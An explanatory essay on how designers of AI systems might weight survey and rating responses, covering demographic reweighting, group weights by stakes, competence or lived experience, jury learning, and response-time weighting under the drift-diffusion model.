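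In *Should it stay, or swerve?*, Habla, Kataria and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,317 Swedes from a university's online panel, stratified by sex, age and education. The participants' average age was 49.4, compared with 49.2 for Swedish adults, and 54 percent were men. They were somewhat richer and better educated than the country as a whole.

In the scenario, a rock falls in front of a self-driving car. The car can hit the rock and kill its passengers, or swerve and kill the pedestrians on a crossing. Each participant decided ten cases with between one and five people on each side. When the pedestrians were adults crossing legally, participants spared them in 78 percent of choices. The figure rose to 89 percent when the pedestrians were children and fell to 61 percent when they were crossing against a red light.

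Both changes go in the same direction as the Moral Machine's preferences for the young and for law-abiding pedestrians. The 78 percent isn't comparable with the website's weak preference for pedestrians, because sparing the pedestrians in the Swedish survey always meant staying on course. Some participants may have chosen to spare them because they didn't want the car to swerve into anybody.

### How much do groups differ?

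Weights only matter when groups answer differently. Much of the recent evidence on how often they do comes from a related task, rating how harmful or offensive a prompt, image or online comment is. AI companies use such ratings to decide what their systems should refuse or avoid producing.

In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3 percent of the variance in the ratings, or 6.9 percent when the model included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27 percent. Men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ratings, and people who had experienced more abuse online gave higher ones.

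Li and colleagues point out that most of the variance was bound to come from the prompts, which ranged from innocent to appalling. A designer also needs to know how far reweighting would move the average, which variance explained doesn't directly measure. Suppose one trait divided the raters into two equal groups and accounted for the whole 2.3 percent. The groups would then differ by about 0.3 standard deviations, which isn't negligible. But if a sample were 70 percent one group and 30 percent the other, reweighting it to equal shares would move the average by only 0.06 standard deviations.

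Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, reported the differences more directly, using AI-generated images. A randomly chosen woman had a 0.55 chance of giving a higher harm score than a randomly chosen man, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The chance was 0.57 for a Black rater compared with a White rater, and 0.503 for a rater from the youngest age group compared with one from the oldest. When raters judged how harmful other people would find the image, the figures for sex and ethnicity fell to 0.52 and 0.53.

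Some apparent differences between groups may come from a few unusual individuals. If one strict older person rates fifty comments, a simple analysis treats the ratings as fifty separate pieces of evidence that older people are strict. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) avoided this by giving every rater a personal baseline. In the two harmful-language datasets it analysed in full, no characteristic of the raters then had a clear effect on its own, but a few combinations did. In one dataset, for instance, hateful words affected older people's ratings more than younger people's.

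A person's demographic group is also a poor guide to their own answers. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained a language model to predict individual ratings of texts for qualities such as offensiveness, politeness and safety. Including a new rater's age, gender, race and education in the input hardly improved the predictions. For raters whose earlier answers were in the training data, including the rater's identity helped much more than including their demographics.

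Nationality and culture may matter as much as the usual demographic traits. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) reanalysed eight datasets in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*. Age, gender and (where recorded) ethnicity accounted for an average of 5.25 percent of the variation in how harsh raters were overall, while a rater's region on the world's "cultural map" accounted for 5.08 percent. Adding culture to a model that already included demographics improved its predictions in six of the eight datasets.

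These averages can hide sharp disagreements about particular items. Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four broad cultural groups and looked for items that exactly one group would probably consider unsafe. Such items made up about 10 percent of most of the datasets. One was a comment calling the Roman Catholic Church disgusting. All five raters from one group found it offensive, while none of the eight from another did. The 10 percent estimate is rough because a group needed only three raters to be counted, and a stricter threshold cut the figure to about 3 percent.

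So designers should check individual cases even when weights barely change the average. But population weights won't always protect the group that objects. If it makes up 10 percent of the target population, correct weighting gives it 10 percent of the vote, and the majority will still label the item safe.

### What weights can't repair

All these methods assume that people who answered are similar to people in the same cell who didn't. Awad and colleagues call this a strong assumption. It may be false, most obviously for the few seventy-year-olds who played the Moral Machine.

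When the assumption fails, weighting can make the result worse. In the invented example, 30 percent of the older respondents would spare the younger victim. Suppose older people who take such surveys are unusual, and the true figure for all older people is 50 percent. Support in the population is then 0.35 × 80 + 0.65 × 50 = 60.5 percent. The unweighted result of 65 percent was only 4.5 points too high, while the weighted result of 47.5 percent is 13 points too low and gives the wrong majority. The sample had too few older people, and those it had were less willing to spare the younger victim than older people in general, so the two errors partly cancelled. Weighting corrected the shortage of older people but magnified the other error by counting those unusual respondents more heavily.

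Dividing people into narrower cells makes the assumption more believable, but it leaves fewer respondents in each cell. If a cell holds 5 percent of the population but only 2 of 1,000 respondents, each gets a weight of 25. If one of them clicks the wrong picture, the national result shifts by 2.5 points. Researchers often cap such weights, which makes the result steadier but leaves the group underrepresented.

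Language models that imitate the missing people may not be a reliable way to fill thin cells. Saakyan and colleagues tested whether four fairly small models could predict the judgements of the four cultural groups. On the only dataset in that test that covered all four groups, the models didn't consistently beat a rule that labelled everything unsafe. Larger models may do better, but a designer would need answers from real members of the group to find out.

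Researchers can weight only by traits they have measured in the sample and know for the population. Awad and colleagues asked visitors about religion and found that it made a small difference to their answers. But only age, sex, income and education appeared in both the survey and the census data, so the weights couldn't correct for religion. Weights also can't correct for how much people care about cars or whether they think it is wrong to count lives at all, because no census records these attitudes.

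Weighting also depends on people telling the truth about themselves, and it gives some of them a reason to lie. In the invented example, a 25-year-old who claims to be 50 raises their answer's weight from 0.5 to nearly 2.17. Money is a more common motive. Saakyan and colleagues note that people with more than one nationality may report whichever one pays best on crowd-working platforms. They therefore prefer to classify raters by country of birth, although people can lie about that too.

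Finally, people may not want to give researchers so much personal information. A combination of age, income, education and religion can identify somebody without a name, and Saakyan and colleagues warn that the risk grows as researchers collect more about each rater. People who refuse to answer are also left out of the weighted results. Only about a fifth of the Moral Machine's visitors filled in the survey, so the others couldn't have been weighted. Maurer and colleagues likewise had to leave out raters who preferred not to state their characteristics.

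### Recruiting better instead

If researchers draw names at random from a list of the whole population, and everybody they contact answers, they don't need to know which traits affect people's answers, because religious people, car enthusiasts and people who dislike surveys will all appear in roughly the right proportions. A small random sample can therefore be more accurate than a huge self-selected one.

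Awad and colleagues did not do this because recruiting representative samples in hundreds of countries would have been extremely difficult, and testing nine factors in each close to impossible. Their objection is much weaker for a system that will operate in one country or needs answers to only a few questions. A designer could use a large volunteer sample to learn which features affect people's judgements, then ask a smaller representative sample about the choices that matter most.

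In practice, not everybody answers. Even with members of a survey panel, Habla and colleagues got usable choices from 1,317 of the 2,500 people they invited. Recruiting well reduces the need for reweighting but usually doesn't remove it.

Designers may even want to recruit a sample that doesn't match the population. Rastogi and colleagues divided people by age, gender and ethnicity into 30 groups and recruited about the same number from each. That gives a small group such as older East Asian men enough raters to analyse, whereas a random sample might include only a handful. If the designers want a national result, they can weight each group by its share of the population.

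## Should some groups count for more than their numbers?

Recruiting and reweighting both aim to give every member of the population the same say. A group weight deliberately gives members of some groups more say than other people. Suppose a survey about kidney allocation counts each dialysis patient's answer five times. This is a population weight if the survey reached only a fifth as many patients as it should have, and it would be unnecessary if the whole country took part. It is a group weight if the survey reached the right number of patients but the designers think patients deserve more say, in which case they would keep it even if everybody answered.

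The default is anonymity, under which nobody's answer counts for more because of who they are. *Equality of power and fair public decision making* notes that political theorists widely define democracy by the equal weight it gives each person's opinion, and the political scientist Robert Dahl based equal weight on the equal worth of all human beings. *Authority, Equality and Democracy* argues that fairness, and not only good government, justifies democratic procedures, and that fairness requires an equal distribution of political power. There is also a practical argument for equal weights, since somebody has to set unequal ones, and the people who lose influence can reasonably ask who that was and why.

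Equal votes don't guarantee equal influence, because the same people may lose every time. Abizadeh argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* that political equality itself can therefore support institutions that limit majorities, such as federalism. Proportional rules deal with part of this problem without giving anyone extra votes, so a designer who wants group weights needs a further reason.

### People with more at stake

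One reason to give some groups extra weight is that a decision may affect them much more than others. Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose in *Democracy and Proportionality* that power should be proportional to people's stakes, meaning how much the choice between the options affects their interests. Feeling strongly about an issue doesn't by itself give someone a stake. In their view, equal votes suit national elections because citizens' stakes are roughly equal there. People already accept unequal power in other cases, as when a town's residents decide a local matter without consulting the rest of the country.

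They back this up with a theorem about weighted majority votes. Between options x and y, person i gets this weight:

weight = |f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|

Here Iᵢ(x) measures how well x serves person i's interests. The function f is concave, so it rises more and more slowly, and a gain counts for more when it goes to somebody badly off. If f is the square root, for example, raising someone from 1 to 4 counts as much as raising someone from 25 to 36. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that if people vote for their own interests, the weighted vote ranks the options by the total of f across everyone. This is because an option wins when its supporters' gains in f add up to more than its opponents' losses, which means its total is higher.

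In this invented example, three people choose a site for a food pantry. To keep the arithmetic simple, f leaves the numbers as they are:

| | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Second person | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Third person | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 19 | 27 | 22 |

With equal votes, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which is Condorcet's problem again. With weights, B beats A by 10 to 2, because the second person cares far more about that choice than the other two do. B also beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 2. This removes the cycle and gives the order B, C, A, which matches the totals.

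Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a vote would still be useful even if the designers could measure stakes this precisely, because they could know how much a decision matters to someone without knowing which option that person prefers. For example, it may be obvious that a new road matters most to the people who live beside it, but not which route they prefer.

The theorem fits moral judgements less well, because it assumes that people vote for their own interests. A 70-year-old on the kidney waiting list has an enormous stake in whether age counts. That is a good reason to protect their interests, but it doesn't make their judgement about age more likely to be right, and might make it less impartial. Brighouse and Fleurbaey don't see a problem with people voting for the general good, since they expect such votes to help the better options. But it's unclear why the size of these voters' personal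 stakes should determine their weight.

Stakes also change with every pair of options, so a single set of weights can't capture them. For a general policy on self-driving cars, stakes may be similar enough to justify equal votes, because nearly everyone is sometimes a passenger and sometimes a pedestrian. Philosophers who discuss weighting votes by how decisions affect people also disagree about the right measure. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, argue that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's version faces serious objections, and defend a rival criterion based on personal autonomy.

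### How the food project set its weights

The food-donation project in Pittsburgh let the participants choose the group weights. Lee and colleagues asked 15 of them how much say each kind of stakeholder should have, and all but one thought it should depend on people's roles. The team averaged their proposals, gave each group its share of 100 votes, and divided those votes equally among the group's members. Each member's model then cast its votes in the Borda count. The final system had 23 models, so the weights changed each group's influence as follows:

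| Group | Models | Share with equal votes | Share the participants chose | Votes per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 412 Food Rescue staff | 3 | 13% | 46% | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 35% | 24% | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 26% | 19% | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 26% | 11% | 1.8 |

Thirteen of the 15 participants gave the staff the most weight, because the staff run the operation and know the whole system. Fourteen put donors last or tied for last, and the donors themselves agreed, since their part ends when the food leaves their doors.

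Weights based only on stakes would be quite different. The families who eat the food probably have the most at stake, but they had no models. Lee and colleagues explain that these families generally didn't know how the food reached them, and that 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them. All but one of the participants were white. Lee and colleagues plan to recruit more widely, but reweighting the existing participants could not have made up for the missing ones.

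The extra votes for staff probably affected the recommendations, because the staff's models put much more weight on travel time and on how recently an organisation had received food. One volunteer worried that they neglected poverty and access to food, which mattered most to her.

In a simulation with 1,760 past donations, the system spread food more evenly than the human dispatchers had. The Gini index, which is 0 when every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 when one gets them all, fell from 68 to 42. The median trip also shortened from 6.15 miles to 5.5. But Lee and colleagues compared their system only with the dispatchers and random choice. They didn't run the same 23 models with equal votes, so the simulation can't show whether the group weights helped.

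### People who are right more often

If some people are better than others at finding the right answer, giving them more votes can make the group more accurate. The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the best weights for a choice between two options in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). A person who is right with probability p should get this weight:

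weight = log(p / (1 − p))

With natural logarithms, somebody who is right 90 percent of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and somebody who is right 60 percent of the time gets 0.41. Five people of the second kind have a combined weight of 2.03, so the first person outvotes them.

To see why, suppose the first person says that the car should stay on course and the other five say that it should swerve. If staying is right, the chance of getting exactly these answers is 0.9 × 0.4⁵, or about 0.0092. If swerving is right, the chance is 0.1 × 0.6⁵, or about 0.0078. So the probability that staying is right is 54 percent. A weighted vote gives the same result because taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. A sixth vote for swerving would make swerving more likely to be right.

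Weaker judges can still improve a group's decision. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) gives the example of a group with two members who are right 90 percent of the time and three who are right 60 percent of the time. An equal vote is right 87.7 percent of the time, which is worse than relying on one of the two strong members alone. The best weights raise this to 92.7 percent, because the two strong members decide when they agree and the other three break the tie when they don't.

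The formula also gives no weight to someone who is right half the time. Someone who is right less often gets a negative weight, which means the group should count their vote for the opposite option.

These results assume that the two options are equally likely to be right before anyone answers, and that people make their mistakes independently. If the five weaker judges learned their views from the same teacher and always answer alike, they provide no more evidence than one of them. Their combined weight should then be 0.41 rather than 2.03.

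The formula also assumes that there is a right answer and that somebody knows how often each person finds it. Nitzan and Paroush had in mind people who share the same objectives but differ in their ability to achieve them, such as the department heads of a firm. Shapley and Grofman mention predicting the price of gold, where anyone can look up a forecaster's record. Nobody has a list of correct answers to kidney dilemmas. Even if moral questions have true answers, a designer would need to know them already to score people's moral accuracy, which would make the survey unnecessary.

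In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill proposed extra votes for educated people because he thought they understood the issues better and were more impartial. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject this. They argue that technical knowledge doesn't give anyone a better understanding of other people's interests or a right to represent them, and that experts can use their knowledge to persuade voters instead. They may accept extra weight for the better informed when everybody has the same interests. They would set a minimum level of moral competence, such as a minimum age, but would treat everyone above it equally. No publicly defensible test exists for ranking adults, and being officially rated as morally inferior would hurt people.

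A designer can use experts' knowledge without giving their values extra weight. In the kidney case, doctors could estimate how many years a transplant would add to each patient's life, and the public could judge how much those years should matter. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, point out that expert committees often have different values from the local community, whose concerns may differ but still be valid.

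### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

Without a list of correct answers, a designer might score people by how often they agree with everyone else. Shapley and Grofman suggest that when a question has no correct answer, researchers can define one as whatever a majority of an infinitely large electorate would choose. Competence then means predicting the majority's choice, so the formula gives less weight to people who disagree with the majority.

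Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied a method of this kind to language models in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*. The models scored how acceptable people's behaviour was in 42,501 everyday conflicts from Reddit. The software estimated a consensus, measured how reliably each model's scores tracked it, and recalculated it with more weight on the reliable models, repeating these steps until the results stabilised. The team then adjusted models that still differed too much from the consensus.

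In an invented example, seven of ten human raters mostly think alike and agree with the consensus on 95 percent of questions. The other three have a different moral outlook and agree with it on 60 percent. Log-odds weighting gives each of the seven a weight of 2.94 and each of the three a weight of 0.41, so the dissenters' share of the vote falls from 30 percent to about 6 percent.

They were already losing most of those disputes, but now they also lose influence when the majority is divided. Suppose the seven split four to three on a new question and all three dissenters side with the smaller group. Their side would win six to four with equal votes, but it loses 10.1 to 11.8 with the new weights.

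This method works well for questions such as whether a photograph contains a dog, where people who often disagree with the rest are probably careless. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that social dilemmas rarely have objectively correct answers, and try to distinguish plausible alternative views from poor performance. But they treat systematic divergence from the consensus as the sign of poor performance, and a thoughtful dissenter would also diverge systematically.

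Asking people the same question twice is a fairer test of carelessness than checking whether they agree with the majority. But participants in the kidney studies contradicted themselves more often on hard cases, so giving consistent respondents more weight would favour people who follow a simple rule over people who see both sides.

### Lived experience and jury learning

Some people may know more about a moral question because of what has happened to them. Philosophers call this a standpoint argument. People who regularly receive racist abuse, for instance, may recognise a coded insult that others would miss. The argument is about competence in judging particular kinds of harm, and it doesn't require anyone to be a better moral judge in general. In *Participatory AI*, Young makes a related case for letting the "insight and expertise" of affected communities direct the development of technology.

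Past exclusion is a different reason for extra weight. If researchers left a group out of earlier surveys, a population weight is enough to restore its proper share. A group weight gives the group more than that share to compensate for past treatment, whether or not its members know more than other people.

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a system that lets a designer act on either reason. They used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people. Their software learns to predict how each of the 17,280 raters would score a new comment. A designer then describes a jury of twelve, for example with six seats for women and six for men. The software fills the seats at random with matching raters and averages their predicted scores. It does this for 100 different juries and takes the median of the averages as the verdict. A comment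 counts as toxic if the verdict is 1 or higher.

A single seat can change the result. If jurors from the group that a comment insults would rate it 1.7 on average and everyone else would rate it 0.8, the jury's average is 0.95 with two seats for that group and 1.025 with three. The designer can also vary the jury by subject, for instance by giving women more seats when a comment is about sexual harassment.

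Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed 16 of them. In the original data, 74 percent of the raters were white. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members, which works out at about three-quarters of the seats, and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. Seven moderators mentioned relevant experience or knowledge as a reason for giving a group more say, and six mentioned marginalisation or historical harm.

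Thirteen said they wanted diversity, equal representation or fairness. But the form listed seven racial categories, and giving each category a similar number of seats is very different from giving each person an equal vote. If the form had split one category in two, a moderator with the same aim might have given the people in it twice as many seats.

On average, the moderators' juries disagreed with a standard classifier on 13.6 percent of comments, mostly ones that had also divided the original raters. Some of these disagreements may be due to better predictions rather than to who sat on the juries, because the jury software predicted ratings more accurately than the classifier when both had to match the same kind of raters.

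The main objection to weighting by experience is that members of a group disagree with one another. Gordon and colleagues measured this by comparing three ways to predict a rater's score. A model given no information about the rater was wrong by an average of 0.90 points. Using the rater's groups, such as their race, gender and politics, reduced the error to 0.81, while using the rater's individual identity reduced it to 0.61. So group membership accounted for less than a third of the improvement. Some of the rest may reflect that certain people give higher scores to everything, but the result is still evidence against treating a group as if it had one opinion.

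This weakens the case for giving a group extra votes, though it doesn't defeat the standpoint argument, which requires only that some members notice what outsiders miss. Extra votes go to every member, including those who never had the relevant experience or drew a different lesson from it. Asking people directly about their experience would be more accurate, and their explanations could also change other people's minds, which extra votes can't do.

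### One vote per person or one per country

A designer of a machine used around the world might want to give each culture an equal say. Chandak and colleagues did this with the Moral Machine data by giving each country's model one vote. Under that rule, one person in Iceland has more than 3,000 times as much influence as one person in India.

Giving each country one vote, instead of each person, can reverse a decision. Suppose 70 million of a large country's 100 million people favour sparing the young, as do 4 million of the 10 million people in each of two smaller countries. Sparing the young then has the support of 78 million out of 120 million people, or 65 percent, but loses by two countries to one.

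Giving countries equal votes stops the largest ones from setting the rules for everybody else, but it doesn't help minorities within a country, and it makes a person's influence depend on where borders are drawn. *On the democratic weights of nations* (2017) finds that fair weights for countries depend on how much people differ within each country compared with how much the countries differ from one another. If opinions are unrelated to nationality, a large country's middle voter will usually be close to the middle of the whole world. Its representative will then often cast the deciding vote, so the country needs less extra weight for its size.

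A world vote is often unnecessary. Under Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle, the people who use a country's roads would decide how cars should behave on them, and a manufacturer can install different settings in different countries. Combining different countries' judgements is harder to avoid for a system that has to treat everyone alike, such as a shared set of rules for an international website.

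### Serving the worst-off group

Designers can also avoid choosing group weights in advance by picking whichever option is best for the least satisfied group. If S_g(x) is group g's average satisfaction with option x, the rule is:

choose the x that maximises the smallest S_g(x)

Here is an invented example, with satisfaction measured from 0 to 10:

| | Group with 90% of people | Group with 10% of people | Average over all people |
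|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 8 | 2 | 7.4 |
| Policy B | 6 | 5 | 5.9 |
| Policy C | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

Policy A has the highest average utility, but it leaves the smaller group with only 2. Policy B raises that to 5 and leaves everyone else moderately worse off, which many people would consider fair. The rule goes further and selects policy C, which takes 0.9 points from nine-tenths of the population to give the others 0.1. It would still select C if the smaller group contained only one person in a thousand. The concave function in Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem is a less extreme alternative, because it lets a designer choose how much priority the worst-off should get.

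The rule requires satisfaction scores that mean the same thing for every group, and it rewards a group for exaggerating its unhappiness. Giving priority to the worst-off is also much easier to defend when the scores measure harm than when they measure opinion. In the earlier example, 10 percent of people wanted cars to favour white pedestrians. If satisfaction means agreement with the machine's policy, they are the worst-off group under equal treatment, and the rule would require concessions to them. If it means how well the policy protects people, the rule would instead give priority to the pedestrians whom the car puts at greatest risk.

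### Gaming, stereotyping and discrimination

Like population weights, group weights give people a reason to lie about who they are. In the food project, a staff member's model had more than eight times as many votes as a donor's, though people couldn't easily pretend to work for 412 Food Rescue. If each group's share is fixed, existing members also gain by keeping others out, because new members dilute their votes without increasing the group's total.

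Designers can cheat as well. Gordon and colleagues included a tool that finds the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. Outsiders can use it to check how much a decision depended on who was on the jury, but a company could also use it to find a respectable-looking jury that gives the verdict it wants. Gordon and colleagues warn that designers could exclude a relevant group or use the jury to avoid blame for their own decisions, and they recommend publishing each jury's composition and letting the people affected challenge it.

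Even when everyone means well, a seat labelled "Black woman" risks stereotyping by suggesting that any Black woman can speak for the others. Gordon and colleagues reduce this risk by modelling individuals and showing how much the verdict varies between juries with the same composition. But for rare combinations of traits, the software has few raters to draw on. Only 54 of the 11,262 raters in the test data were conservative Hispanic men, and the team had to drop about 4 percent of the requested jurors because the full dataset didn't have enough matching raters. Filling such seats also requires collecting private information, such as people's sexual orientation, which could leak.

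Weights based on race or sex may also be illegal. Hawaii once allowed only people of Hawaiian ancestry to elect the trustees of a state agency that ran programmes for their benefit. The US Supreme Court struck down the restriction in Rice v. Cayetano (2000) because it limited voting by race, even though it could be defended as giving power to those with the most at stake. The law may treat a company's panel of raters differently from a public election, but a public hospital that weighted patients' answers by race could expect a similar challenge. Weights based on people's roles, like those in the food project, carry less legal risk.

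## Should quick or slow answers count for more?

A group weight depends on who gives an answer. Designers could instead give extra weight to views that people hold strongly, whoever those people are. Suppose 100 people have to choose which of two food pantries, A or B, gets a donation. Sixty slightly favour A, by 1 point on some common scale, and forty strongly favour B, by 3 points. A wins a majority vote by 60 to 40. But if we count points for A as positive and points for B as negative, the average utility is:

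0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

So average utility favours B.

Designers who want to side with the forty need a way to measure how strongly people feel. They could ask, but people use rating scales differently and have a reason to exaggerate. Some researchers therefore want to use response time, which a website can record without asking anything extra. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) cites many experiments in which people decided faster when they clearly preferred one option and more slowly when the two were nearly tied.

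### The drift-diffusion model

The standard explanation of this pattern is the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff described in 1978. In the model, a marker starts at zero when a person begins to compare the options. The person's preference pushes the marker steadily towards A or B, while random noise moves it back and forth. The person chooses A if the marker reaches +b and B if it reaches −b. The steady push is the drift, v, which measures how strongly the person favours A. The distance b is the threshold, which is higher for more cautious people.

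Two formulas follow:

P(chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2bv))

average time = b × tanh(bv) / v

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. When v is zero, the average time is b². With a threshold of 1, the formulas give:

| Strength of preference | Chance of choosing the favoured option | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

The units of time are arbitrary. If an indifferent person takes eight seconds on average, one unit is eight seconds.

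Without response times, this is the Bradley-Terry model again, and choices alone can't settle the pantry example. About 53 percent of answers would favour A, because some of the people who slightly prefer A would choose B by chance. A public in which everybody favours A by 0.06 points would produce the same 53 percent. Average utility favours B in the divided public and A in the nearly indifferent one, but collecting more choices would never distinguish them. Response times would, because they average 0.59 in the divided public and 1.00 in the other.

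### Turning times into weights

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, worked out how to recover average utility from anonymous answers, even if each person answers only one question. They record a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, multiply it by a weight that depends on the response time, and take the average:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ zᵢ × w_b(tᵢ)

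Here zᵢ is person i's choice, tᵢ is their response time and n is the number of people. The weight function is:

w_b(t) = [Σ (c_k²/t − 1) × e^(−c_k²/(2t))] / [Σ (−1)^k × c_k × e^(−c_k²/(2t))], where c_k = (2k + 1)b

Both sums run over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, but the first few terms are enough in practice. With a threshold of 1, the weights fall quickly:

| Response time | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.0 |
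| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.004 |

An answer that takes a quarter of a unit counts about 19 times as much as one that takes a full unit, and nearly 800 times as much as one that takes two.

If someone with strength v answered the same question many times, their choices would average tanh(bv). Echenique and colleagues found the weight function that makes the same person's weights average v / tanh(bv). Under the model, the time a person with a fixed preference takes doesn't depend on which option they choose, so their weighted choices average the product of these two averages, which is v. In the pantry example, the weights average 1.31 for people who slightly favour A and 3.01 for people who strongly favour B, and the estimate is −0.6, the correct value. Echenique and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average for any mixture of preferences, and that no other smooth weight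 function has this property.

The proof takes the threshold as known, which it never is. To estimate it, they use the quickest answers, because a high threshold makes very quick answers rare:

b ≈ [log L(λ) − log L(4λ)] / √(2λ), where L(λ) is the average of e^(−λt)

When λ is large, e^(−λt) is close to zero for all but the quickest answers. As the sample grows and λ slowly rises, this estimate approaches the true threshold and the estimate of average utility approaches its true value.

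The method also works for preference vectors. Each person's choice, multiplied by its weight, is a very noisy measurement of the gap between their scores for the two options. An ordinary regression of these measurements on the differences between the options' features gives the public's average vector. Noothigattu and colleagues first fitted a separate vector to each person, which this method doesn't require.

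It still needs an assumption that makes one person's strength comparable with another's. Echenique and colleagues assume that everyone has the same threshold. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming everyone's answers are equally noisy.

### Tests on money, images and chatbot replies

Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 13,793 choices made by 98 people. Each choice was between a smaller sum today and a larger one between a day and a year later. They fitted a preference vector to each participant's choices and averaged the vectors. They then treated the choices as anonymous and tried to recover the direction of that average.

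They measured success by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. It reached about 0.998 with response times and levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994 without them. These correspond to errors of roughly 3.6 and 6.5 degrees. By the earlier agreement formula, the estimate with response times would rank about 98 percent of pairs as the target does, a small improvement on about 96 percent without them.

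More importantly, the participants were choosing what they wanted for themselves, not making moral judgements, and each made about 140 very similar choices. The target also came from choices alone, so the test couldn't show whether equally quick answers from two people express equally strong preferences.

Sawarni and colleagues use response times for another purpose. They assume that everyone shares the same scores, and want to learn those scores from less data. If the threshold is 1, there is a neat formula for the strength of the shared preference:

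strength = average choice / average time

Response times are most useful when people nearly always agree. A preference of strength 3 produces the favoured choice 99.8 percent of the time and one of strength 4 does so 99.97 percent of the time, so it would take thousands of answers to tell them apart from choices alone. Their average response times, 0.33 and 0.25, are much easier to distinguish. Sawarni and colleagues developed a training method based on this formula that tolerates errors in the estimated times, and it beat methods that use only choices. But they simulated all the response times, even in a test that used a real collection of AI-generated images, so the results depend on people behaving as the model predicts.

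Their formula wouldn't help the forty people who strongly favour pantry B. The average choice in that example is 0.06 and the average time is 0.59, so the formula gives +0.10 and picks A. A method that uses response times gives strong preferences their full weight only if it also allows for people who disagree.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) accounts for some people being slower than others. It sorts each person's comparisons from fastest to slowest, then trains a model to give larger score gaps to the faster ones. It never compares two people's speeds, so nobody loses influence by being slow. In simulations, it matched the accuracy of an ordinary Bradley-Terry model while using 61 to 83 percent as much data.

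Kaufmann and colleagues tested real response times on comparisons of language-model replies by 227 crowdworkers and found them a poor guide to the strength of a preference. The workers also had to rate and explain their preferences, which may have distorted the times. Agreement among the four people who judged each pair was a better guide, and using it raised the model's score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points. Using the workers' own statements of whether a preference was slight or clear raised the score by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

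Comparing each person only with themselves protects slow people, but it can reveal only which of a person's own preferences are strongest. It can't show that forty people care three times as much about the pantries as the other sixty do, which is the kind of comparison average utility depends on.

### Slow answers as careful answers

People may also answer slowly because they are thinking hard. If reflection improves moral judgement, designers should give slow answers more weight, whereas Echenique and colleagues' method gives them less.

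The best-known evidence for this reading comes from the psychologist Joshua Greene, who was also lead author on the 2016 machine ethics position paper. In one dilemma he used, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pushes a man off a footbridge into its path. Most people say pushing him is wrong. Those who favour pushing, the "utilitarian" answer, usually take longer to respond. Greene explains the delay with his dual-process theory, in which slower reasoning sometimes overrides a quick, intuitive reaction against harming someone.

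A simpler explanation is that unusual answers tend to be slow whatever their content. Most people oppose pushing, so someone who favours it is often giving an answer that is unusual for them. Baron, Gürçay and colleagues (2012), in *Use of a Rasch model to predict response times*, separated the two explanations with a method from educational testing. A Rasch model gives each pupil an ability and each question a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between them. Here "ability" is a person's tendency to give utilitarian answers, and "difficulty" is how strongly a dilemma discourages them. When the two are equal, the person is equally likely to give either answer.

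If utilitarian answers required an extra step of reasoning, they should still be slower at that point. Baron and colleagues found in five data sets that the two kinds of answer took equally long there, and that people were slowest overall there. This fits the drift-diffusion model, in which a slow answer usually means the choice was close.

The same comparison across 26 experiments shows a difference of almost exactly zero. It also shows that people who give more utilitarian answers are slightly slower whichever answer they give. The effect is small, but it means that weighting answers by response time isn't morally neutral. Favouring quick answers would tilt the result a little towards people who think in terms of rules such as "don't kill", and favouring slow ones would tilt it towards people who add up consequences.

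Other researchers have changed how much people think, rather than only timing them. They set time limits, imposed delays, made participants memorise patterns of dots while they answered, or told them to reason carefully. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) combined 68 such studies with 14,003 participants in total. More reflection raised support for sacrificing one person to save several by 0.06 standard deviations, which would turn an even split into roughly 53 to 47. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.057), and there were signs that journals had been less likely to publish small studies with the opposite result. One standard correction for this moved the estimate to −0.02.

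So slowing people down doesn't reliably push them towards one side of these dilemmas. It could still improve their judgements in ways these studies didn't measure, since there is no established correct answer to the footbridge dilemma. But in the kidney studies by Boerstler and colleagues, people took longer over hard pairs when they went against their usual choice, so a rule that favoured slow answers would favour the answers that represented them least.

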